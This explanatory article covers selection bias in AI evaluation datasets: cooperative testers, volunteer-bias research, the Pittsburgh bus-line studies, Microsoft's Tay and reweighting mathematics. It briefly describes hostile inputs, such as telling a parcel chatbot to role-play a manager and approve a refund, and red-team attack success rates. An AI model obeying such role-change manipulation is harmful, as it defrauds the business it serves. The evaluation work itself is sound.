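# Selection bias from cooperative users in AI evaluation datasets

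## How test users differ from real users

An evaluation set is the collection of inputs used to test an AI system. For a chatbot, the inputs are messages or whole conversations, and the score summarizes its performance, for example as the share of questions it answered correctly. People tend to treat these scores as forecasts. If a customer-service chatbot solves 90% of the problems in the evaluation set, the company expects it to solve about 90% after release, which is reasonable only if the set resembles what customers will send.

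Evaluation datasets often don't reflect real use, partly because of who supplies the inputs. These people are usually volunteers, paid crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for a fee), existing customers or the developer's own staff. Most are cooperative users, meaning they try to be clear, follow the task and do not try to break the system. The wider public includes many such people, but also people who are in a hurry, confused about what the system is for, or trying to make it misbehave. People in these last three groups have little reason to sign up as testers.

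Selection bias arises when the chance of entering a sample is related to what the sample is meant to measure. Suppose patient people are more likely to become testers, and the chatbot does better with them. The score will then overstate how well the chatbot handles its target population, which is all the inputs the score is meant to cover.

A survey of 3,116 fruit growers shows how voluntary response can bias a sample, and the bias can be measured because the true average was known. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) report the figures, which come from the statistician William Cochran, in *People studying people*. The 300 growers who answered the first mailing of a questionnaire owned an average of 456 trees each, while the average for all the growers was 329. Two more mailings brought in another 977 replies and lowered the average among respondents to 385, still 56 trees too high. Growers with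 large orchards were quicker to answer, and the later mailings reduced the error because they brought in different growers. More replies from the quick responders would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

### Where the inputs come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are published evaluation sets used to compare systems. Of these, 43.3% included new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model (many did more than one of these). The paper treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. By that standard the sampling is weak, since only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling and 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain. Many of these benchmarks consist of exam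 questions or coding problems that involve no user, so the figures show how the field generally samples items, not what share of evaluation sets have overly polite testers.

When researchers do recruit people, they may recruit very few and give them a script. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), for example, describes a customer-service chatbot that tries to gather useful information during a conversation. Six people tested it and its rivals by playing customers. The researchers supplied their queries, but the testers could decide whether to answer the chatbot's questions. The paper justifies using six people by citing the cost of human studies and established practice. Six may be enough to rank a few chatbots, but none of these testers had a real problem to resolve, such as a disputed bill.

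In *Conversational Information Seeking*, Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) argue that the main difference between controlled studies and real use is motivation. Real users have needs of their own, which they may not have worked out yet, and they can leave when the system performs badly or something else distracts them. Controlled studies are still useful because they let a developer test one component of an unfinished system under fixed conditions. Zamani and colleagues regard observation of real users as the gold standard for judging a finished system as a whole.

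### Careless, strange and hostile inputs

Three sorts of input tend to go missing when the testers are cooperative. Take a parcel company's chatbot.

- A careless input is one that somebody wrote without effort. It may be mistyped, incomplete or contradictory, or lack a fact the system needs: "wheres my pakage its been a week", with no tracking number.
- A strange input is of a kind the designers did not expect, though its sender means no harm. A customer might want to post a sourdough starter to a sister and ask whether it will need feeding on the way.
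- The sender of a hostile input wants to abuse the system or to make it do what it should refuse. A customer whose parcel arrived intact might order the chatbot to play a generous manager and approve a refund.

Evaluators can estimate how often careless and strange inputs occur. If 8% of this month's messages lack a tracking number, next month's share will probably be similar, because the people who forgot the number were not responding to any weakness in the chatbot. An evaluator can measure that share in a sample of real messages and match it in the test. Strange inputs are harder to handle because any one kind may be very rare, but their combined rate can still be estimated.

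Hostile users adapt. Someone who wants an undeserved refund reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again. If a wording works, they may post it where thousands of others can copy it. A company's count of last month's attacks is a poor guide to next month's, because the attackers will know more and the company may have changed its defences. Testing against hostile users requires people who deliberately look for weaknesses.

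The wording of a message does not always show what kind of user sent it. "Just give me the refund" could come from a fraudster or from a customer who is tired of typing.

### People who agree to be studied

Psychologists encountered cooperative test subjects decades before chatbot testing began. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes an experimenter who asked casual acquaintances for a favour, then told them to do five push-ups. They were incredulous and asked why. People who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically asked "Where?" when given the same request.

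For his research on hypnosis, Orne looked for a task so pointless that ordinary people would abandon it, but could not find one. In one attempt, each subject got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. The experimenter took away the subject's watch and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours the subject was still working, and the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. When asked afterwards, they said they had taken the exercise for an endurance test or something similar.

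Orne concluded that volunteers want to be a "good subject". They assume the study is important, want it to work, and often ask at the end whether they have ruined it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that let a subject guess what the experimenter hopes to find, from campus rumour to the experimental procedure itself.

The push-ups and the torn paper are thin evidence. Orne called the work highly informal, with three or four people in each group. Later research on demand characteristics is much larger, and its results are less dramatic. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave subjects cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small, but the effects varied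 so much that a new study might find a large shift towards the hypothesis or a moderate one away from it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no effect among 2,254 online participants.

For AI testing, though, the dispute over guessing the hypothesis matters little. A crowdworker who doesn't know which result the developer wants can still be far more patient than a customer, and the sheets of digits tested patience. Psychologists also disagreed with Orne about motives. Milton Rosenberg thought subjects were anxious to look good, and Stanley Milgram thought they obeyed authority. Either motive would keep a tester working after a customer had given up.

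Orne's subjects had already agreed to take part. Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow spent years studying which people agree, and collected the results in *The Volunteer Subject* (1975). Researchers usually asked for volunteers in a group whose members had all taken some test or given their details anyway, such as a college class, and then compared those who volunteered with those who did not. Rosnow and Rosenthal restate the findings in their later book. In 92% of the 26 studies that examined education, volunteers were significantly better educated than non-volunteers, and in none were they significantly less educated. Volunteers also tended to have higher social status, score higher on intelligence tests, be more sociable and want other people's approval more.

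However, volunteers were also more likely to seek excitement and hold unconventional views, so a panel of them may well include a few people who send strange inputs, though they don't seem to be careless. In one study, Rosnow and Rosenthal repeated some questions within a questionnaire, and volunteers' answers to them were more consistent than non-volunteers' (a median correlation of 0.68 against 0.48). The two psychologists remark that volunteers provided "better data", which was true for their purpose, but a chatbot also has to handle input from careless users. Attendance filters the sample a second time, since across 20 studies the median share of recruits who never turned up was almost a third.

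Rosnow and Rosenthal admit that their method, mostly counting significant results, was crude. Their evidence is also old, and much of it comes from students. It covers personality and background, not how people talk to machines.

### One telephone line, two groups of callers

In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) tested the difference on Let's Go, an automated telephone service that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. It answered the transport authority's calls at night and at weekends, when no human operator was on duty. The researchers first read 15 papers to learn how their field normally recruited test callers, then followed the most common practice. They brought 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh into a laboratory, let them try the system for two minutes, and had them make three calls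 from a landline, each about an assigned trip. Payment did not depend on success. The team compared the 102 usable calls with 200 calls from the general public over four days.

The recruited callers completed their task in 80.7% of calls and the public in 67%. Recruited callers said more in each turn and took more turns. Members of the public interrupted more, used the telephone keypad more and asked for help more often, and more of what they said fell outside the categories the system could recognise. The team transcribed the opening utterances by hand and found only background noise in 2% of those from the laboratory and 20% of those from the public line. Most members of the public began with a route number, because they knew their bus and wanted its time, while recruited callers, who had a map showing a start and a destination, often began with a place.

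The two groups did not differ much on some measures. Both supplied information in a similar share of their turns, and the speech recogniser rejected about as many turns from each. Ai and colleagues warn against relying much on the recogniser's figures because they came from its own automatic logs. Completion rates were also measured automatically. A call counted as complete once the system had looked something up and told the caller the result, whether or not it was what the caller wanted.

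It is also hard to tell how much of the gap came from the people themselves. The students sat in a quiet room, while a member of the public might be standing in the street, worried about missing the bus. The students' tasks may also have been harder than the average real call, because their trips were assigned and one required a change of buses, which Let's Go could not handle properly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) distinguishes the content that goes into a model, the task the model performs and the context of the interaction. All three differed between the laboratory and the public line. Separating their effects is unnecessary for predicting how the system will perform with the public, who will call from their usual surroundings, but it matters for repairing the test. Recruiting a more varied set of students into the same quiet room would probably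 have left much of the gap in place.

A 2010 competition on the same telephone line gave a more worrying result. In *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, Black, Burger and colleagues had callers, mainly speech researchers, try several systems on set tasks. The team then connected the three most stable systems to real callers. People checked whether each call had ended with a correct answer.

| System | Correct result, test callers | Correct result, real callers |
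|---|---|---|
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |

Each system had 75 to 91 test calls, so the small drops for SYS4 and SYS1 could be chance. The drop for SYS3 was too large to be chance, and it moved that system out of first place, so anyone who had chosen a system based on the controlled test would have chosen the wrong one.

Black and colleagues trace much of the fall to speech recognition. SYS3 misrecognised 27.9% of words from test callers and 42.5% from real ones, while SYS4's error rate rose only from 27.5% to 35.7%. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, whereas SYS3 gave callers more freedom. The researchers who tested the systems may have spoken in a way the systems could handle regardless of how they were prompted, which would have hidden the advantage of SYS4's stricter questions.

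### Tay

People who phone about a bus mostly want to know when it runs, but some users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, wanted to see it misbehave. Within a day Tay was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, then a corporate vice president at Microsoft, gave the company's account in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. According to Lee, the developers had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Once they were comfortable with how people were using it, they opened it to a broader public. In the first 24 hours, a subset of users exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this one.

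If the account is right, Microsoft gained confidence from extensive studies with a varied group of people, but the studies gave no warning of the attack. A group can vary in age and background without including anyone hostile. The attackers also worked together, and testers who each chat with the system alone will not reproduce that, however rude some of them are.

The case is weaker evidence about the test users. Microsoft did not publish what they had typed, so outsiders cannot check whether they were politer than the public. Nor can anyone judge whether a different panel would have found the vulnerability, because Lee did not say what it was. The post is also a company's explanation of its own failure, and some critics blamed Microsoft's design decisions, according to a later account in the AI Incident Database. Tay picked up language from its users and repeated it unprompted. When someone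 asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, its reply mentioned Hitler. A fixed evaluation set, even one full of abusive messages, could have missed behaviour that Tay acquired only after release.

Lee's post also mentions XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot with some 40 million users in China, whose success had encouraged the company to try something similar in a very different culture. XiaoIce's users were real, and there were far more of them than anyone could recruit for a test, but they differed from the public that would use Tay.

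## Deciding what the score claims and how far the wrong users can move it

Before the parcel company tests its chatbot, it has to decide what the score should mean. It may want to know how often the chatbot will fail in use, for example by giving the wrong delivery date. It may want to know whether the chatbot can withstand a given kind of pressure, such as a customer who makes up to 20 attempts to get an undeserved refund. Or it may want to know which failures are possible at all, such as whether any message can make the chatbot reveal another customer's address. The company needs a different sample of inputs to answer each question.

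### Frequency, pressure and existence

A claim about frequency concerns prevalence, the share of inputs or responses in the target population that have a given property. To estimate it, the evaluator needs a random sample from that population, or at least a sample in which each input had a known chance of selection. Routine messages have to appear in proportion, even if the repeats add little new information. If 90% of customers ask where their parcel is, about 90% of the sampled messages should be that question.

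The evaluator also has to say what the percentage counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 chatbot. On 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. A claim about how often users receive harmful responses needs the rate per response.

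To support a claim about how a system behaves under pressure, the evaluator runs a stress test, picking inputs because they are likely to cause failure. The score doesn't measure how common failures are in ordinary use, because the evaluator chose how many difficult inputs to include and how difficult to make them. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the system to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this rate has a clear meaning only alongside a threat model, which specifies the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and what counts as success. They compare careless use of these rates to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

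A model's score for resisting attacks depends heavily on how many attempts each attacker gets. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers could adjust their approach after each reply, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the model would resist 99% of attackers who tried once but only 37% of those who tried 100 times. A resistance score should therefore always come with the number of attempts.

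To show that a failure exists, testers need only one reproducible example, so their sample doesn't have to resemble real use. Finding no failure is weak evidence that none exists because, as Kaur points out, a model capable of a rare harmful output will pass a test almost as often as a model incapable of it.

These needs conflict, so one score cannot support all three claims. A random sample of customer messages may contain only a few attacks, most of them half-hearted. A set with enough serious attacks to test resistance contains far too many to estimate prevalence. Using real messages does not resolve the conflict. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and it warns in its system card that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning there about its tests for users under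 18.

A set of hard inputs may be useful for comparing two models on such inputs, but it can predict poorly whether failures in use will rise or fall. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), one such set predicted the direction of change correctly in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for a uniform sample of real traffic.

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) to stress-test applications, and field testing to study how people use AI in ordinary conditions. Red teaming can support claims about how a system behaves under pressure or whether a failure can occur, and field testing comes closest to supporting a claim about how often it occurs.

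### How the mix of inputs changes the score

A shortage of uncooperative users affects a claim about frequency in a way that an evaluator can calculate. The calculation begins by sorting inputs into groups, called strata. For each stratum, let *P* be its share of inputs in use, *Q* its share of the evaluation set and *r* the system's failure rate on it. Adding up over all the strata gives:

true failure rate = sum of *P* × *r*

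measured failure rate = sum of *Q* × *r*

bias = measured rate − true rate = sum of (*Q* − *P*) × *r*

We assume for now that the failure rate within each stratum is the same in the evaluation set as in use. The table applies the formulas to two invented models. Its evaluation set is roughly what would result if recruitment and cleaning kept every ordinary input but lost nine in ten of the others.

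| Stratum | Share in use | Share of evaluation set | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 98.9% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Careless or strange | 7% | 0.8% | 8% | 12% |
| Hostile | 3% | 0.3% | 20% | 30% |
| **All inputs, evaluation set** | | | **1.11%** | **0.88%** |
| **All inputs, in use** | | | **2.06%** | **2.37%** |

Model B does better on the evaluation set but worse in use. At a million inputs a month, a company that chose B based on the test would get about 23,700 failures instead of 20,600.

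According to the formula, the excess of ordinary inputs adds 0.09 percentage points to A's measured failure rate. The shortage of careless and strange inputs subtracts 0.50 points, and the shortage of hostile inputs subtracts 0.54. The measured rate is therefore 0.95 points too low. B's error is 1.49 points, because B does worse than A on the underrepresented inputs.

If the gap between two models is the same in every stratum, an unrepresentative evaluation set still compares them fairly, even though their scores may be wrong. The two biases are then equal and cancel out. Here B is slightly better on ordinary inputs and much worse on the rest. If careless, strange and hostile inputs keep their proportions to one another, B is the better choice only while they make up less than about 4.9% of use. They make up 1.1% of the evaluation set and 10% of use, so B scores higher on the evaluation set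 but is the worse choice in use. The bus-line competition in Pittsburgh, where the system that led with test callers lost its lead with real ones, suggests that such reversals also happen outside invented examples.

The bias disappears if the shares match, or if the system fails equally often in every stratum. It can also make the system look worse than it is, because real users send plenty of messages like "ok thanks", which are hard to get wrong, and an evaluation set may leave them out. So an evaluator who finds that a type of input is missing should also find out how often the system fails on it.

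Some evidence suggests that systems do worse on inputs unlike those their developers collected. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared users' prompts with the data used to train models to follow instructions, and found that larger differences were associated with worse performance after release. This finding is a correlation and concerns training data, so it does not show how large the bias in any particular evaluation set will be.

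### Reweighting

If the evaluator knows the true shares, they can correct the score by counting the scarce inputs more heavily. Suppose the evaluation set has 10,000 inputs and the chatbot receives a million a month. The 9,890 ordinary inputs in the set represent 900,000 real ones, so each gets a weight of 91. Each of the 80 careless or strange inputs gets a weight of 875, and each of the 30 hostile inputs gets 1,000. The evaluator adds up the weights of the inputs on which a model failed and divides by a million. On average this gives the true failure rates, 2.06% for A and 2.37% for B.

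But the estimate is much noisier than the original score. One more failure among the 30 hostile inputs raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error for A, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.32 points, slightly more than the 0.31-point gap between the two models. Reweighting has removed the bias, but the evaluator still can't confidently say which model is better. An evaluator who plans the weights before sampling can avoid much of this noise by including more of the rare inputs.

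The true shares may also be uncertain, because someone has to estimate them from real traffic, where hostile inputs are not always recognisable. If hostile inputs made up 5% of use instead of 3%, and ordinary inputs 88%, A's failure rate would be 2.44%.

Reweighting fails when a stratum is empty. If the evaluation set has no hostile inputs, the evaluator has no failure rate to weight for them. Based on the other two strata, A's failures on ordinary, careless and strange inputs amount to 1.46% of all use. Hostile inputs are another 3% of use, and A might fail on none or all of them, so its true failure rate lies somewhere between 1.46% and 4.46%. For B the range is 1.47% to 4.47%. The ranges are almost identical, so the test gives practically no help in choosing between the models.

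Dropping the empty stratum and rescaling the other two so that their shares add up to 100% gives a failure rate of about 1.5% for both models. This assumes that each model also fails on about 1.5% of hostile inputs, when the real figures are 20% and 30%. An evaluator who wants a narrower range should state an assumption and defend it. For example, if A fails on at most half of hostile inputs, its overall failure rate is at most 2.96%.

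Even the wide range depends on knowing that hostile inputs are only 3% of use. Without that kind of knowledge, Kaur explains, a system could pass every test while all its failures occurred on a type of input that the test almost never included but users sent constantly. A perfect test result then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. To get a limit, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the test inputs to real ones.

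Reweighting also fails when cooperative and uncooperative people differ within a stratum. A tester asked to write a careless message might leave out the tracking number. A real customer might leave it out, describe the wrong parcel and stop replying when the chatbot asks for details. Both belong in the careless stratum, but the real customer is harder to handle. If A fails on 8% of the careless and strange inputs in the evaluation set but 16% of those in use, its true failure rate is 2.62%. The reweighted score remains 2.06%, because the weights correct only each stratum's share of the inputs.

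A small difference in the ordinary stratum can distort the result almost as much, because most inputs fall in that stratum. If A fails on 1.5% of real customers' ordinary inputs instead of 1%, its overall failure rate rises by 0.45 percentage points.

Finer strata can reduce this problem, for example by separating messages with a tracking number from those without one, or short conversations from long ones. But each split leaves fewer inputs per stratum, and some strata may be empty. Some differences are also hard to see in the text, such as whether someone calling the Pittsburgh bus line was in a quiet room or on the street.

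### Why a larger sample may not help

A company with millions of conversations from consenting users may expect the sheer number to make up for these problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a formula that shows when it will not:

error of the sample average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the quantity of interest varies across the population. *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. If failed conversations are less likely than successful ones to enter the sample, *ρ* is negative and the measured failure rate is too low. The formula is exact for any sample, however it was collected, provided that the recorded values are correct. Grading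 mistakes are a separate source of error.

Suppose a chatbot has had a billion conversations and failed in 2% of them. A million of these come from users who agreed to let the company study their conversations, and the failure rate in that million is 1%. An estimate based on that million is therefore one percentage point too low, an error of −0.01.

The sampled fraction *f* is 0.001, so the square root is about 31.6. For a failure rate of 2%, *σ* is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98, which is 0.14. The formula then gives *ρ* = −0.01 / (31.6 × 0.14), or about −0.0023.

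A random sample of *m* conversations would have a typical error of 0.14 / √*m*, which equals 0.01 when *m* is 196. For estimating the failure rate, the million conversations are therefore about as accurate as 196 chosen at random. Statisticians call 196 the effective sample size.

A correlation of −0.0023 is large for a sample that contains only one conversation in a thousand. The sample includes 10,000 of the 20 million failed conversations, or one in 2,000, and 990,000 of the 980 million successful ones, or about one in 990. So a failed conversation is about half as likely as a successful one to be included. That could easily happen if people who had a bad experience were less willing to share it.

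As with the fruit growers who answered first, collecting more data the same way would not help. If the company gathered ten million conversations and failed ones were still half as likely to be included, the measured rate would still be about 1%. The company would also become more confident in the wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox ("The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). The usual 95% confidence interval for the million conversations runs from 0.98% to 1.02%, which already excludes the true 2%, and with ten million it would be narrower.

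Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention to the survey. He then imagined combining all the pre-election polls, which at a rough guess might cover 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the combined polls would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Their margin of error would be about five percentage points, while a naive calculation from 2.3 million responses would give 0.06 points. Meng ignored other problems, such as people who changed their minds.

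Large datasets can still be useful, depending on the share of the population they cover and how people came to be in them. Meng compares a survey of 1% of a population, in which 60% of those selected respond, with administrative records that cover 80% of it. The records give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. A company that can lawfully analyse nearly all its conversations may therefore do better with that collection than with a small survey that many users ignore. This argument doesn't apply to a collection of a million conversations out of a billion, which covers only 0.1% of the population.

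Weights can reduce the error here too, but they seldom remove it. The right weight for a conversation is inversely proportional to its chance of entering the sample, which a company rarely knows when users decide whether to consent. The company can estimate that chance, but a conversation with a very small estimate gets a very large weight, so one mistaken estimate can dominate the result. Meng also shows that very uneven weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation enough to offset the increase.

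The company cannot calculate *ρ* from the million conversations alone, because they contain no information about the people who stayed out. It also needs the true rate, which has to come from another source. Pollsters use the election result, and *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake (2021)* used official vaccination figures to measure the error in very large surveys. A chatbot company might estimate the true rate by checking a small random sample of all conversations, if its privacy rules allow. A random sample of 10,000 would typically be wrong by 0.14 percentage points, one-seventh of the error from the million conversations.

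If the company cannot take such a sample, it can at least report how the result would change under different assumptions about who consented. A measured failure rate of 1% implies a true rate of about 1.5% if failed conversations were two-thirds as likely as successful ones to enter the sample, 2% if they were half as likely and 3.9% if they were a quarter as likely.

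## Checking what recruitment and cleaning leave out

An evaluation set can lose nine in ten of its uncooperative users without anyone deciding to exclude them, because several of the many steps between an input's author and the finished set tend to remove the same sort of input. The sampling frame is the set of inputs still available for sampling after consent rules and exclusions. An auditor checks who or what drops out at each step from author to evaluation set.

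| Step | Who or what tends to drop out |
|---|---|
| Invitation | People who never see it or ignore it |
| Consent | People who distrust the company or plan to misbehave |
| Instructions | People who misunderstand what the system is for |
| Assigned tasks | Needs that the designers did not think of |
| Pay on approval | Half-finished and uncooperative work |
| Platform conduct rules | Abuse, unless the task asks for it |
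| Attention checks | People who do not read carefully |
| Moderation | Hostile inputs and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Removal of personal data | Messages with names, addresses or account numbers |
| Quality filters | Short, vague, repeated or confused inputs |

The auditor still has to check each step, because a step can remove clear messages instead of unclear ones. If the parcel company deletes every message that contains a tracking number, it loses its clearest messages and keeps those from people who forgot the number. Replacing each number with a placeholder keeps both kinds of message but hides which customers mistyped a digit.

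### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers rarely have the problem that the chatbot is supposed to solve, so researchers have to supply one. In *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 12 datasets for chatbots that take the initiative in a conversation, and classed the users' needs in eight of them as fabricated. For one of these eight, crowdworkers played people seeking emotional support for an imagined problem. For another, researchers rewrote clear questions to make them ambiguous.

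People type different things when their need is invented. A worker told to buy something under a given price will probably stick to the limit, whereas a real shopper, as Zamani and colleagues note, may be flexible or ask about value for money. The parcel company's task description would probably include a tracking number, so workers wouldn't be looking for a delivery card as they typed, and most would copy the number into their first message.

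Crowdworkers may also be more polite than people with real problems, but the evidence is mixed. Deng and colleagues scored the datasets with Perspective API, an automated tool that rates toxicity. Crowdworkers' emotional-support conversations scored 0.076, while two sets of counselling-video transcripts scored 0.151 and 0.122. The researchers conclude that crowdworkers' dialogues are generally safer than real ones.

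Their other figures support this less. A crowdsourced set of haggling conversations scored 0.160, higher than either counselling set, and a set they describe as created from search-engine logs scored only 0.052. The three datasets from real use average 0.108, only slightly above the 0.096 average for the five produced by crowdworkers. The subject probably matters a lot, since people argue when they haggle but seldom insult a search engine. Even the two counselling sets differ in medium, since one is spoken and the other typed.

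Crowdworkers also know that someone will judge their work before paying for it. Rejection is rare, at least on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports an approval rate of about 99.7% across 712,930 submissions there. But the threat can still affect behaviour, because some studies admit only workers with approval rates above 98%. A worker who sends a chatbot half a sentence and leaves risks rejection, and one who writes unrequested abuse may also break the platform's conduct rules.

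Attention checks remove careless people more directly. A typical one is an instruction to choose "disagree" for a particular item, which catches respondents who aren't reading. A comprehension check is a question about a passage they have just seen. Discarding people who fail makes sense in a study of considered opinions, but many chatbot users don't read carefully, so a chatbot's evaluation set needs to include people like them.

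These checks are also poor at catching people who use AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 crowdworkers about drones and privacy, and let them continue whether or not they passed a comprehension check. The main analysis covered 199 people, 46 of whom the researchers suspected of using AI because of their copy-and-paste patterns or their own admission. Of these 46, 67.4% passed the check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Dropping everyone who failed would have removed 14 apparently unaided people, kept 31 of the 46 suspects, and reduced the suspects' share of the sample only from 23% to 18%.

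### Crowdworkers who use AI

A worker who gives the task to a chatbot may submit something longer and tidier than they would have typed. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers to one open question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest, and were more alike. Although these were survey answers, a worker who asked an AI to write a customer's complaint might well get similar prose, in which case the evaluation set would test one language model on another's writing.

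Estimates of how often survey participants use AI vary widely. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork platform, and required an approval rate above 98% on both. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, so the approval requirement did little to keep AI out. Each sample had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

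Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence, though only for Prolific. They obtained the chat histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to the studies those workers had completed. ChatGPT had supplied or contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. The 1% figure may be too low because about three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services. It may also be too high because the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

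An average of 1% does not guarantee that a particular evaluation set is clean. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer and better-paid studies, and writing realistic conversations takes time. A small set could also include one of the few heavy AI users, who might write much of it unless the company limits each person's contributions. The date of collection matters too. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those from after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

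Researchers often have to rely on their own judgement to identify AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen such answers. The most common clue was an AI-like style, and 13.6% of those 44 kept the answers without treating them differently. Deleting everything that sounds like AI can also remove human answers, because some people write fluent, formal messages.

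Trying to prevent AI use can also go wrong. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were very low quality, with answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Asking Prolific workers not to use AI went better, with suspected cases falling from four in 50 to none, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Volunteers

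Many volunteers take part because they are interested in AI. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a public website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Someone who wants to compare models has a reason to invent a difficult question and doesn't need help with a practical problem, such as finding a parcel. Some visitors are also highly skilled. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* says that Arena Expert, a ranking the site launched in November 2025, uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Other visitors make less effort. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from 2024 and found that the duplicate prompts were largely greetings.

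Education matters, and so does experience with chatbots. People who use them every day know to include an order number and to rephrase a question when the answer doesn't address it. A company that recruits testers through a technology newsletter will get many such people and few who have never used a chatbot.

Even people who have joined can skip individual questions. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collects votes on models' answers, but its annotators can opt out of voting or skip any vote. Those in a hurry probably skip more often, so the votes may come mainly from people with time to read two answers.

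Opening a test to everyone should bring in less cooperative people, but researchers may not be able to use what they send. In *APEACH*, Yang, Jang and Cho (2022) set out to build a Korean evaluation set for hate speech detection software. They first tried a public web page where anyone could type. Visitors showed what they call "uncontrollable behaviors". The text was often poor, some of it contained personal information or raised licensing problems, and the team kept no logs.

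Yang and colleagues then hired writers through a crowdsourcing platform, which hid the writers' identities from the researchers so that the writers could produce hateful sentences without embarrassment. Each candidate wrote ten texts in a tutorial. The team screened out people who often wrote the wrong kind of text, and also checked for single-character entries and copies of the examples. The 154 candidates admitted, out of 230, wrote up to 40 texts each, hateful or harmless as instructed, on ten topics such as nationality and appearance. The finished set has 3,770 sentences, about half of them hateful.

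The researchers had good reasons for the change, which let them pay the writers, protect their privacy, cover all ten topics and prevent a few people from dominating the set. But the hate speech they obtained came from people who follow instructions. A detector in use will also receive the kinds of input the public typed on that web page, including single characters and copied text. Without logs, nobody can say how common those inputs were or how well a detector would have handled them. A team in this position could count each kind of behaviour without storing the text. Paying people to attack a system can restore some of the missing hostility, although these people are also recruited.

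### Existing customers

Current customers have real needs, so their conversations avoid the problems of role play. But a sample of current customers leaves out people who have given up on the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 customers try it in January, and 200 of them write in a way it handles badly. If 60% of those 200 stop using it, compared with 10% of the rest, February's users will include 80 of them and 720 others. Their share will have fallen from 20% to 10%, so the chatbot's results will look better even though nobody has improved it.

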